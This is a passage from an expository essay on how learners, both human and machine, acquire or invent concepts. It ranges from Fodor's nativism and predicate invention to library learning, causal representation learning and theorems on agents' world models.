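5. A primitive concept isn't a combination of other concepts, so only a symbol for that same concept can express it. The learner would need that symbol first, so nobody learns primitive concepts.

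The robot that built "round" from "rarge" and "lound" fits this description. Fodor would say it learned which things roll, using a formula its language could already express.

How much this implies depends on how many concepts are primitive. If "ball" is a combination of pixel values and arithmetic, a learner needs to start with only those, and hardly anyone on the emergence side would object to building them in. But Fodor noted that attempts to define everyday words in simpler terms almost always fail, and concluded that most everyday concepts are primitive, even "carburettor". This inference is weak, because a program can recognise carburettors by combining thousands of simple operations, even if nobody could turn them into a dictionary definition.

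*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out that Fodor allowed for concepts that are neither learned nor innate. A blow to the head or a surgeon might conceivably give someone a concept. He reserved "learning" for cases in which the data confirm what the learner comes to think. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), by 1998 he held that people acquire a concept by "locking" onto the property it stands for, without testing any hypothesis. If experience can produce concepts in that way, a learner may gain one without going through step 1.

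### Replies from psychology and philosophy

The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence reject step 1. Suppose a child sees a tapir for the first time and somebody names it. The child stores what the animal looks like and assumes that other animals of its kind share some hidden nature. Tapirs then activate a new mental symbol. The child never tested a hypothesis that contained the concept "tapir", but what it stored came from the data, so it seems fair to call this learning. Fodor's defenders can answer that the new symbol is short for "animal of the same kind as that one", which the child could already think. Margolis and Laurence's account also relies on the child's assumption about hidden natures, which may itself be innate.

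The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children build new concepts by bootstrapping, and her main example is counting. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. Over the next year or more, they learn to hand over one toy when asked for one, then two, then three. Then they seem to grasp the remaining words together, by realising that each next word in the list means one more toy. The memorised list serves as a row of empty placeholders, and the child fills them by noticing that the order of the words matches the order of the amounts. Carey holds that the child could not have expressed "seven" using their earlier ideas.

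The weak point is the leap from three to the rest of the numbers, which requires a child to be able to think "next word" and "one more" already. Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the evidence up to three also fits a system in which the numbers start over after a while, like the hours on a clock. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman's 2012 computer model of this kind of learning did discover counting, but its language could express counting from the start because it included operations on sets and the ability to define a procedure in terms of itself.

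The psychologist Steven Piantadosi later accepted that some starting language is necessary and asked how small it can be. His answer uses combinatory logic, which has two symbols and two rules:

- K x y becomes x.
- S x y z becomes x z (y z).

A learner can build "true" and "false" from S and K, although neither symbol has anything to do with truth. "True" must pick the first of two options, and "false" the second. K already picks the first. S K picks the second, because S K x y becomes K y (x y), which becomes y. "P and Q" is then P Q (S K), which returns Q if P is true and "false" if P is false. Piantadosi's learner is given facts about how some new symbols should combine, and searches for combinations of S and K that reproduce those facts. Because S and K can express any computation, the learner can model numbers, lists or family trees in the same way.

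Fodor's conclusion still strictly holds here, since the learner didn't learn S or K. But if the only primitives are two symbols for rearranging other symbols, the claim that nobody learns a primitive concept is no longer a reason to think that "number" or "ball" must be built in.

### Expressible and available

The disagreement with Fodor is partly about what it takes to have a concept. A concept is expressible if some combination of the learner's symbols has the right content, and available if the learner can find and use that combination in the time it has. Fodor's argument is about which concepts are expressible, but a robot that has to catch a ball in the next second needs concepts that are available.

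In the 1980s Solomonoff defined a solution's "conceptual jump size" to measure the difference. It is the time it takes to test the solution, divided by the probability that the learner's current concepts give it. Suppose a solution takes 40 bits to write. Its probability is 2^−40, so the jump is about a trillion tests. Now suppose 30 of those bits are a part that the learner found while solving an earlier problem and stored under a 5-bit name. The solution then takes 15 bits, and the jump shrinks to about 33,000 tests. Storing the part doesn't change what the language can express, but it cuts the total search time to roughly a thousandth of the original, even counting the billion or so tests it took to find the part.

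Chaudhry (2026), in *Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to let the language model Mistral-7B add concepts while it works. When the model is unsure of the next word, a second neural network proposes new "concept subspaces", each a set of 16 directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional internal state. The system keeps a proposal only if it reduces error by more than a penalty for its complexity, and then strengthens those directions whenever the concept seems relevant. Chaudhry reports gains of 12 to 18 points on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

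He describes this as creating structure that may exist nowhere in the original model. But the added signal is a projection of the internal state the model had already computed, so it can't add a distinction that the model's states lacked. It can make an existing distinction easier for later layers to use, which here counts as making a concept available.

### Inventing a predicate

Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that began around 1990, makes it easy to check whether a concept is new, because the learner's vocabulary is written out in full. The learner receives examples and a list of predicates, such as "mother" and "father", and looks for logical rules that cover the examples. Predicate invention means adding a predicate that wasn't on the list.

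*Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) gives the simplest case. A learner that has only "mother" and "father" needs four rules to define "grandparent", one each for mother's mother, mother's father, father's mother and father's father. Each rule contains three relations, so the definition has length 12. If the learner invents "parent", it needs two rules to define it and one to define "grandparent", for a total length of 7. Adding "great-grandparent" takes eight more rules with a total length of 32 in the old vocabulary, but only one rule of length 4 in the new one.

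A learner can invent a new concept to make its rules more compact. Stahl's *Predicate Invention in ILP* describes CIGOL, a program that introduces a new predicate whenever doing so shrinks its set of rules.

A learner doesn't need "parent", though, because it can replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs. In *Predicate Invention in Inductive Program Synthesis*, Flener calls an invented predicate necessary only if no finite program in the old vocabulary can do the same task. He shows that a necessary predicate always has a recursive definition, one that refers to itself, because otherwise it could be replaced just as "parent" can.

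His example is sorting a list by first sorting everything after the first item and then inserting that item in its place. A learner that starts with no other predicates and chooses this method has to invent "insert", which is recursive. If the learner already has "permutation" and "ordered", it doesn't need "insert", because it can define a sorted list as a permutation that is in order. But sorting by searching through permutations is impractical for long lists. A list of ten items has 3,628,800 permutations, while sorting it by insertion takes at most 45 comparisons.

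### Turning an infinite list of axioms into a finite one

Suppose a learner's language contains only "and", "not", "every", "some" and "is the same as". It can express that there are infinitely many things with an endless list of sentences: "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things" and so on. No finite list is enough, because any sentence that follows from the endless list also follows from finitely many of its members, and those are all true in a large enough finite world.

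Now give the learner one new predicate, "comes before", and three axioms:

- Nothing comes before itself.
- If a comes before b, and b comes before c, then a comes before c.
- Everything comes before something.

By the third axiom, everything comes before something, so we can start with anything and always move to a later thing. We can't return to a thing we have already passed, because by the second axiom it would then come before itself. There must therefore be infinitely many things.

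Stephen Kleene proved in 1952 that added predicates can do this for a very wide range of theories. Craig and Vaught (1958), in *Finite Axiomatizability using additional predicates*, summarised his result and examined when it holds. Pakhomov and Visser (2017), in *On a question of Krajewski's*, prove it under these conditions:

1. The theory is in first-order logic (the logic of "every" and "some" applied to things) and has a finite vocabulary.
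2. The theory is recursively enumerable, which means that a program can list everything that follows from it.
3. If the language includes "is the same as", the theory is true only in infinite worlds.
4. At least one of the added predicates relates two or more things, as "comes before" does.

Some finite set of axioms in the larger vocabulary then implies the whole original theory and nothing else in the old vocabulary.

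The second condition is unavoidable, since a program can list everything that follows from finitely many axioms. The third can be relaxed to allow finitely many different finite worlds, and it is unnecessary if the language lacks "is the same as". The fourth excludes learners that can only add words for properties, like "red". If finitely many axioms use only such words and are true in some infinite world, they are also true in some finite one.

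"Comes before" is an awkward case for Fodor. The old language can't define it because it can't distinguish one thing from another, let alone order them. The learner uses a previously meaningless symbol, which gets its meaning from the axioms around it. This contradicts step 3 if we take the old language to be all the learner has. Fodor could reply that the axioms don't pick out one order, and that the learner has to understand "every", "some" and predicates in general. Both points are true, but they concern the grammar of the learner's language and don't show that "comes before" was in it.

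However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the new concepts will be useful. In Kleene's proof, as the logician Richard Zach explains, the new predicates describe a little arithmetic, enough to number the sentences of the old theory and define truth for them. The last axiom states that all axioms of the theory are true. A theory about emeralds and a theory about family trees would get the same new predicates. The universal machine that counts as a "feature" in the theory of Franz and colleagues likewise contains nothing specific to the data it is used to describe.

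Stahl takes Kleene's theorem to guarantee that a learner will succeed if it invents the right predicates, but describes several problems. A finite set of examples never requires a new predicate, because the learner can use the list of examples as its theory. When there are infinitely many examples, no general method can decide whether a new predicate is necessary. *The Appropriateness of Predicate Invention as Bias Shift Operation in ILP* proves that new predicates don't help in some restricted languages. The data also contain no direct information about the new predicate. In Flener's example, four sorted lists yield six examples of "insert", and the learner has to ask a person about three of them.

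### Concepts as conjectures

Karl Popper held that we invent theories, and the concepts in them, in response to problems and then try to refute them, rather than deriving them from observations. To show that observers first need to know what to look for, he once began a lecture by telling his students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe.

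This view fits predicate invention well, but it leaves open where the conjectures come from. In *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and Hsu, 2026), a language model generates them from the data, as new predicates with names and definitions. The logic programming language Prolog runs the predicates, and the language model uses the results to try again. The system adds predicates that work to a pool for later tasks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this kind of predicate invention a research programme rather than a completed result, because a formal check can't show that a predicate corresponds to anything real.

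It is also only weak evidence that concepts can emerge from scratch, because a predicate that is new to Prolog will often express a concept the language model has already learned. The model was trained on human writing about parents, sorting and many other subjects.

### Storing parts in a library

Library learning applies the idea behind "parent" to programs. The learner repeats four steps:

1. Solve as many tasks as possible with the current vocabulary and a limited amount of time.
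2. Search the solutions for fragments that recur.
3. Store a fragment under a name if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together (a two-part code).
4. Go back to the tasks that remain unsolved and treat the new name as a single symbol.

If we represent a program as a tree, we can measure its length by counting nodes. Suppose a fragment of 5 nodes occurs 6 times. Writing it out each time takes 30 nodes. Defining it once takes 5, and calling it by name 6 times takes another 6, for a total of 11. A fragment that occurs once is not worth storing, because defining and calling it takes 6 nodes instead of 5. In general, a fragment of s nodes that occurs n times is worth storing if s × n is greater than s + n.

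In the 1970s, Gerard Wolff wrote programs that read text with the spaces removed. They found the neighbouring elements that occurred together most often, joined them into a new element and repeated the process. Many of the resulting chunks were words, although the programs had started with only letters. *SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to shorten the written instructions that AI agents accumulate. It turns a repeated procedure into a shared one only when defining and referring to it takes less text than repeating it.

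The best-known system is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It alternates between a "wake" phase, in which a neural network guides the search for programs, and a "sleep" phase, in which it compresses recurring parts of those programs into a growing library. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, credit it with learning to write programs for complex text editing and drawing tasks by building increasingly complex functions from earlier ones. DreamCoder also learned a function that returns the n-th largest element of a list, and it sorted lists by calling that function for each position. Its starting vocabulary lacked this function, so the concept emerged in the sense used here, although the language could already express it.

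### People store what they will need later

A fragment's past uses are a good guide to its value only if future tasks resemble past ones. Suppose our 5-node fragment has occurred once. The learner shouldn't store it based on that use alone. But if the learner expects three more uses, storing the fragment reduces the expected total across all four uses from 20 nodes to 9.

Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, tested which of these things people do. They recruited 60 participants online, 30 for each of two experiments. Participants had to reproduce black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. They started with six simple patterns, including a line, a diagonal and a square outline, and seven operations, such as adding two patterns or inverting one. They could save any intermediate result as a "helper" and use it in all later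 tasks.

The experiments differed in how the patterns were related. In the first, most of the 14 patterns were modifications of earlier ones, so saving finished patterns works well. For example, the second pattern was the first plus a square, and the third was the second inverted. In the second experiment, the 16 patterns came in groups of four. Each group shared a hidden part that participants never saw as a target. The four patterns each combined this part with a simple pattern in a different way: adding the simple pattern, subtracting it, taking the overlap, and inverting the hidden part before adding. The researchers made sure that deriving a pattern from another in its group was never shorter than using the hidden part.

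They compared people with six computer models:

| Model | What it stores | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| No library | nothing | ran out of its computing budget on pattern 7 of the first experiment and pattern 9 of the second |
| Greedy | each finished pattern | completed the first experiment, failed from pattern 9 of the second |
| Random | randomly chosen intermediate steps | failed on the last four patterns of the first experiment |
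| Past compression | the parts that best compress all solutions so far, as in DreamCoder | completed both |
| GPT-5.2 without history | functions it chooses to define | completed both |
| GPT-5.2 with history | the same, but it also sees all earlier patterns | completed both |

People completed 92.4 percent of the patterns in the first experiment and 81.9 percent in the second. Almost everyone saved helpers, with an average of 1.16 new ones per pattern in the first experiment and 1.30 in the second. People needed 3.93 and 4.51 steps per pattern, compared with 8.64 and 9.56 for programs that used only the original shapes and operations. Those programs became longer as the patterns became more complex, while people took roughly the same number of steps.

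The main test was how well the saved helpers compressed the solutions to the whole series, including later patterns. In the first experiment, people's helpers and the past-compression model's helpers both did about as well as the best helpers chosen with hindsight. In the second, people's helpers still came close to the best and consistently beat those of both the past-compression model and GPT-5.2. People had saved helpers that would be useful for later patterns, which compression of the past alone didn't predict.

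This is good evidence against that particular model of past compression, but it is less conclusive about how people create helpers. Hernandez Cano and colleagues didn't build a learner that predicts future tasks, so their results are consistent with prospective compression but don't show that people use it. The past-compression model could store only parts of the short programs it had found, and people may have built the patterns in ways that revealed the hidden part sooner. The comparison also used the helpers that participants created most often as a group, which removes individual mistakes. According to the appendix, the researchers excluded nine participants for not engaging with the task, leaving 26 and 25, while the main text reports results for 30 in each experiment.

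Even so, as the study points out, which concepts are worth storing depends on what the learner expects to do next, and the simple arithmetic leaves this out. A designer could supply that expectation, but the learner could also form it by looking for patterns in the sequence of tasks, as it does in everything else.

The researchers also proved that finding the best single helper is NP-complete, even for very simple programs, so no known method is fast in every case. A learner with many past solutions therefore generally has to use shortcuts to choose what to store.

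### Many stored parts go unused

A stored part makes a concept available only if the learner later uses it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether this happens in two systems that use language models to build libraries for mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are intermediate results that might help with other problems. It had stored more than 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in two successful proofs, and none appeared in three. TroVE writes Python functions to solve word problems, and ended up with 15 functions. Across 3,201 problems, only three correct solutions reused any of them, and the only two functions reused were tests for prime numbers and perfect squares.

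Both systems had nevertheless scored better than simpler ones. Later studies attributed the higher scores to greater computing time. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 6 to 14 times as much computing time as an attempt by a simpler system without a library. With equal computing budgets and the small model GPT-4o-mini, the simpler system solved 35.9 percent of the problems and LEGO-Prover solved 17.5 percent. With two stronger models, the systems performed about equally well. The researchers found no sign that LEGO-Prover had reused lemmas in modified form either.

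Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, gave TroVE and a version of it without a library 15 attempts each per problem. The version without a library solved 24 percent of the problems, twice its originally reported score. TroVE solved 25 percent after the researchers fixed an error that had lowered its score.

These results don't show that library learning is impossible. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the word problems had too little in common for a learned library to help much, and that Python's standard libraries already contained most of the parts they did share.

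Newer agents reuse more of what they store. *SkillCraft* (2026) reports that agents used each stored skill 2.3 to 3.0 times on average in easy tasks and 3.0 to 4.9 times in hard ones, though the tasks were designed to reward reuse. In *SkillAny* (2026), a web-browsing agent used stored skills in 31 to 56 percent of its steps. Reuse also depends on the model. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o stored more skills and used them less, because it tended to save solutions to specific tasks without merging them into general ones.

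*SEAR* (2026) studied agents that write programs for robots. Anthropic's Opus model reused 202 different skills, but most skills in the libraries were never used, and the most-used tenth accounted for 40 to 68 percent of all uses. On one set of tasks, a library raised the two weakest models' success rates by 33 and 39 points where they had mostly failed without one, but by only 2 and 4 points where they had already done well.

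Unused parts can do harm because the learner has to choose among everything it has stored. Picking one of 8 skills takes 3 bits, and picking one of 202 takes almost 8. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) describes an experiment with 38 task-model pairs in which every skill had helped on its own. When researchers enlarged the libraries to 202 skills, the success rate fell by 21 points.

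## What can a learner find by acting that it cannot find by watching?

A learner can only compress what is in its record, and some features of the world leave no trace there until somebody interferes with them. Suppose a closed box has a button, a lamp and a hidden switch. Each press of the button flips the switch between left and right, and the lamp flashes only when the switch moves from left to right. A learner that only watches the box always sees a dark lamp, and compressing that record will never produce the concept of a switch. A learner that presses the button soon finds that every second press makes the lamp flash.

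### Making states out of histories

The learner that presses can reconstruct the switch without starting out with a variable for it. It groups its past histories by what they imply about the future (assuming that both starting positions are equally likely):

| What has happened so far | Chance that the next press brings a flash |
|---|---|
| waited | 1/2 |
| pressed (flash), waited | 0 |
| pressed (dark), pressed (flash), waited twice | 0 |
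| pressed (dark) | 1 |
| pressed (flash), pressed (dark), waited | 1 |

Two histories belong to the same state if they lead to the same predictions for every future course of action. The four histories that contain a press form two states, which match the two positions of the switch. The history without a press forms its own state, because the learner doesn't know the switch's position yet.

Physicists call such groups causal states, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989 for sequences without actions. In computer science, Michael Littman and colleagues proposed predictive state representations in 2001, which describe a state by the probabilities that a few tests will succeed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines a test as a sequence of actions together with a set of possible observations. Two histories are distinguishable if some test is more likely to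 succeed after one than after the other.

For the box, one test is enough. Let p be the probability that the next press brings a flash. The test "press twice and see no flash, then a flash" succeeds with probability 1 − p, and the probability of every other test can be calculated from p in the same way. Waiting leaves p unchanged, a press with a flash sets it to 0, and a press without one sets it to 1. So p can replace a variable for the switch, although it is defined only in terms of presses and flashes.

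This is emergence in a fairly strong sense, but the definition doesn't include a method for finding the states. No complete history occurs twice in one life, so the learner can't count what usually follows it and has to guess which differences between histories it can ignore.

### Scoring a guess by its code length

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to score such guesses. A guess is a map Φ that assigns a state to every history h, and its cost is

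Cost(Φ | h) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(Φ),

where CL stands for code length. The code treats each state as depending only on the previous state and action. It also charges about ½ log₂ n bits for every probability that the learner has to estimate from n observations.

In Hutter's example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, at every step. Its reward is twice the previous toss plus the current one. (It has only one possible action, so there is nothing to decide.) Hutter compares maps that remember the last k tosses, leaving out the cost of the map itself. For 1,000 steps, his formulas give these code lengths:

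| Tosses remembered | States | Bits for the states | Bits for the rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,716 | 143 | 1,859 |

A map that keeps no tosses is too coarse, because each reward looks like a random choice among four values and takes 2 bits to encode. If the map keeps two tosses, the state determines the reward. Keeping more doesn't improve the predictions, but the learner has to estimate more probabilities, so the total code gets longer again. Keeping one toss shortens the code for each reward by a bit but adds a bit for each state, so it is no better than keeping none. Hutter expects approximate maps to do better than this in more realistic problems.

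We can use the same score to find the switch in our box. Suppose each flash brings a reward of 1 and the agent presses the button at random on half of 1,000 steps. With a single state, the agent can predict the result of each press no better than chance, and the total is about 510 bits. With one state for "the last press brought a flash" and another for "the last press brought no flash", the agent can predict every flash. The total falls to about 30 bits, plus the description of the map.

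However, the agent can pick this map only if it is among the candidates. A map that keeps only the last k steps fails whenever the last press was more than k steps ago. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) describes a wider class, automata that compute the next state from the current state and the next observation. An automaton that also takes presses as input needs only two states here. Hutter considers inventing good candidates the hardest part of the problem.

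The score also requires a reward. It never codes the observations, so if flashes brought no reward, a model with a single state would score best. Hutter designed it this way because he wants a robot to ignore most of what its camera records. Unlike AIXI, which remembers its whole history, this agent keeps only what helps it predict rewards.

Finally, the states are labels with no internal structure. A robot might have a state 17 and a state 18 that differ only in where the ball is, but no separate variable for the ball's position. Hutter acknowledges that this limits the method to very simple tasks, and leaves structured states to a second paper.

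### Why a pile of pictures is not enough

Separate variables are harder to find than states. Suppose a robot receives photographs of balls, where each ball's position z₁ and size z₂ are independent and follow a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

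w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The rotated variables w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. Moving a ball without changing its size changes both of them, so neither is "position" or "size". But a model that starts from w₁ and w₂, rotates them back and draws the ball produces the same photographs, with the same frequencies, as a model that starts from position and size. The robot therefore can't work out which pair of variables to use from photographs alone, however many it sees.

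In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent variables with a density can be mixed into new variables with the same joint distribution. One way is to stretch the scale of each variable until it becomes a standard Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. A representation is disentangled if each of its components corresponds to one of the true variables. Locatello and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from observations alone, without inductive biases about both the models and the data.

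This is Goodman's problem again, with continuous variables. It is a strong objection to anyone who expects a good fit to the data to reveal the right concepts, but it is less of a problem for compression. In a two-part code, the two models give the photographs the same probability, so the part that encodes the photographs is equally long for both, but the part that encodes the model may differ. If a program that draws balls from position and size is shorter than one that has to rotate two numbers first, a preference for short programs will select position and size. Which program is shorter again depends on the reference machine. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) similarly concedes that the theorem doesn't account for the structure of real data, which may lead some methods to the right variables in practice.

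The theorem also concerns unordered photographs. In a video, a ball's position may change from frame to frame while its size stays the same, and a passive learner can use that difference.

### What a push adds

Suppose the robot now pushes the balls before taking a second set of photographs, which doubles the spread of their positions and leaves their sizes unchanged. Position then has a variance of 4, and size still has a variance of 1. The rotated variables w₁ and w₂ each have a variance of 2.5, but they are no longer independent, because their covariance is −1.5. Only z₁ and z₂ are independent in both sets, so the learner can now distinguish them from w₁ and w₂.

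The robot has to assume that its camera works the same way in both sets, and that the true variables stay independent when it pushes. If its motors had changed w₁ and left w₂ alone, it would have found w₁ and w₂ instead. A designer who chooses the motors therefore influences which variables the robot finds, without naming any of them.

Real variables also influence one another, so the learner has to recover the causal graph, which shows which hidden variables directly affect which others. The field of causal representation learning studies when this is possible. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that, in a linear setting with d hidden variables, at least d suitably different environments are enough to determine the variables and their graph, up to a limited ambiguity. An environment here is a set of data collected under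 the same conditions, such as before or after a particular kind of push.

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, reduced the number of environments to about the logarithm of d. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The hidden variables influence one another linearly, and the observations are a fixed linear mixture of them that loses no information.
2. One environment is undisturbed. In each of the others, an intervention holds some of the variables constant.
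3. For any two variables, some environment disturbs the first but not the second, and another disturbs the second but not the first.
4. The learner sees data at two levels of random noise, and the ratio between the levels is different for each variable.

Under these conditions, the data determine the graph, the hidden variables and which variables each intervention disturbed, but not the variables' order or units. For example, six disturbed environments are enough for 20 variables, because there are 20 ways to choose three environments out of six and we can disturb each variable in a different set of three. If each intervention disturbed only one variable, the number of environments would have to grow in proportion to the number of variables. Lee and colleagues also prove bounds for finite amounts of data, whereas most work in the field assumes unlimited data.

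Cameras don't mix hidden variables linearly. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) drops the assumptions that mixing is linear and that each intervention disturbs only one variable. It assumes instead that the causal mechanisms change sufficiently between environments while the mixing stays fixed. The learner then recovers the whole graph, but its estimate of a variable may be mixed with a "surrounding parent", which directly affects both that variable and everything that variable affects. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists other results that use pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention, like those a robot collects whenever it moves something.

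These theorems don't strictly require the learner to act. Someone else can intervene, as long as the learner knows which observations belong to which environment. The theorems also assume that the world has a fixed set of hidden variables of the right kind, so they establish when a learner can find such variables, but not whether a real room contains them.

Interventions also matter when the variables are already visible. Suppose the lamp on our box always comes on with a buzzer. The lamp might trigger the buzzer, the buzzer might trigger the lamp, or a timer might trigger both, and a passive record could look the same in all three cases. We could distinguish them by disconnecting the lamp and then the buzzer. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state the general rule that, without further assumptions, observational data don't determine what would happen if someone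 intervened.

The rule also applies to abstractions. In one example, a scientist studying the effect of food on body weight replaces the carbohydrates, fat and protein in a dish with a single variable, calories. This works only if dishes with equal calories have equal effects. The scientist could test this by swapping fat for carbohydrates while keeping the calories constant.

### An agent that infers mass and charge

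Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, built a small agent that has to discover unobserved variables by experimenting. Its world contains 27 objects that it knows only by number. Each object has a mass, a size and a charge. Each of these variables has three possible values, and the agent perceives none of them. It can choose from six experiments, such as weighing an object or passing it near a compass. Each variable determines the outcomes of two experiments. In each round, the agent gets a random object, picks an experiment, predicts one of three outcomes and receives a reward if the prediction is right.

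The agent's memory is a network with three layers: 27 nodes for the objects, nine intermediate nodes with no initial meaning, and 18 nodes for the predictions. To make a prediction, the agent goes from the object to an intermediate node and then to a prediction, choosing each connection with a probability proportional to its weight. A correct prediction strengthens the two connections that led to it. Under a "boredom" rule, the agent moves on from an experiment once it strongly favours one outcome for that object.

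After 5 million rounds, the agent was right at least 90 percent of the time, and its intermediate nodes had formed groups of three. Each object had a strong connection to about one node in each group, and each group predicted the same two experiments, so the groups worked like mass, size and charge. Across 20 agents, the analysis found an average of 3.00 variables.

Such labels are useful because they reduce what the agent has to store. A table of all outcomes has 27 × 6 = 162 entries. With labels, the agent needs only 99, made up of three labels for each object (81) and two predictions for each of the nine labels (18). If each variable affected only one experiment, the labels would save nothing, because the table would have 81 entries and the labels would need 90. Ried and colleagues note that an intermediate node would then merely copy the outcome of an experiment.

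The labels also let the agents generalise. When the researchers withheld all feedback on one combination of object and experiment, the agents predicted its outcome correctly 69 percent of the time on average, though results varied widely. An agent without the intermediate layer stayed at chance (33 percent), because nothing it had learned from the object's other experiments applied to the missing one.

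But the agent without the intermediate layer needed only 10,000 rounds to learn the combinations it could practise, one five-hundredth as many as the agent with the layer. Learning the abstraction also took much more training as the number of hidden variables grew. The researchers trained agents for 500,000 rounds with two variables, 5 million with three and 50 million with four.

This is good evidence that trial and error can produce concepts that no sensor supplies. But the researchers set the number of intermediate nodes equal to the number of values in the world, three for each of three variables. In preliminary tests, fewer nodes made abstraction much harder, while extra nodes slowed learning only slightly. The researchers also chose experiments that each depend on a single variable, and much of the separation of mass from charge came from that choice.

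### Must a competent agent have a model of its world?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can use the world itself as its model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, from video generators to simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

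The proof extracts these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a push gets a ball into a hole 70 percent of the time. We offer the agent two ways to succeed:

- push the ball 50 times and get it in at most k times
- push it 50 times and get it in more than k times.

The agent's first action has to show which option it has chosen. If k is 10, a competent agent chooses "more than k", and if k is 45, it chooses "at most k". It switches somewhere near k = 35, and 35/50 is 0.7. We can repeat this for every state and action without looking inside the agent.

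For an agent whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, on all goals with up to n sub-goals, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it reaches its minimum success rate on long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract any information about P from the choices of agents that care only about the next step, even if those agents always choose optimally.

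The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and doesn't choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the state, provided δ is below 1/2.

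Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of that extension. An agent that receives the same observation in every state must still know how the hidden states work, because its goals refer to those states. It may even achieve a goal without noticing. If we describe the goals in terms of observations instead, an optimal agent no longer needs to know the underlying world.

The theorem can't show that an agent would learn to divide the world into "ball in hole" and "ball not in hole", because whoever writes down the goals and states has already made that division. This is its main limitation for our question. The theorem also doesn't determine the form of the agent's model, which could be compact rules about balls or a huge table of what to do for each goal. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

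### Goals decide which distinctions are worth keeping

Nayebi proved a related result about memory. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether the next press of our button will bring a flash. If its memory doesn't distinguish a last press that brought a flash from one that didn't, it has to bet the same way in both cases. When both are equally common, it loses half its bets. An agent that rarely loses must therefore remember whether the last press brought a flash.

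The pressure to keep a distinction depends on how much it affects the bets. If one outcome has a probability of p and the other 1 − p, let m be the distance between p and 1/2. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w loses a fraction

w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

of the success it could have had. If p is 1, always betting wrong costs the agent everything. If p is 0.55, it costs only 18 percent. An agent can therefore ignore small differences and still do fairly well. It can ignore differences that its goals never test at no cost at all.

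An agent that only gets new goals in an unchanged world also needn't know whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp, as long as it can predict them together. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, in which an agent needs a causal model because it must adapt to many changes in its environment. For example, if someone might disconnect the lamp, the agent has a reason to know how that would affect the buzzer.

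Abel asks that an abstraction preserve the ability to behave nearly optimally, so its quality depends on the task. Hutter gives the example of a camera image whose tiny details don't matter to someone driving a car but matter a great deal to someone buying a painting that might be a copy. If all tasks were equally likely, as Bennett assumes, they would give a learner no reason to prefer one set of distinctions over another. A designer who rewards a robot for catching balls gives it such a reason, even without ever telling it what a ball is.

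## Would different learners arrive at the same abstractions?

Two learners can make all the same predictions using different concepts. Quine made this problem well known in 1975, and the two models of the ball photographs, one using position and size and the other using mixtures of them, are a simple example. If learners usually differ in this way, their concepts depend heavily on their starting points, and a designer who chooses a starting point largely chooses the concepts too. But if learners with very different starting points arrive at the same abstractions, those abstractions depend more on the world than on the designer's choices.

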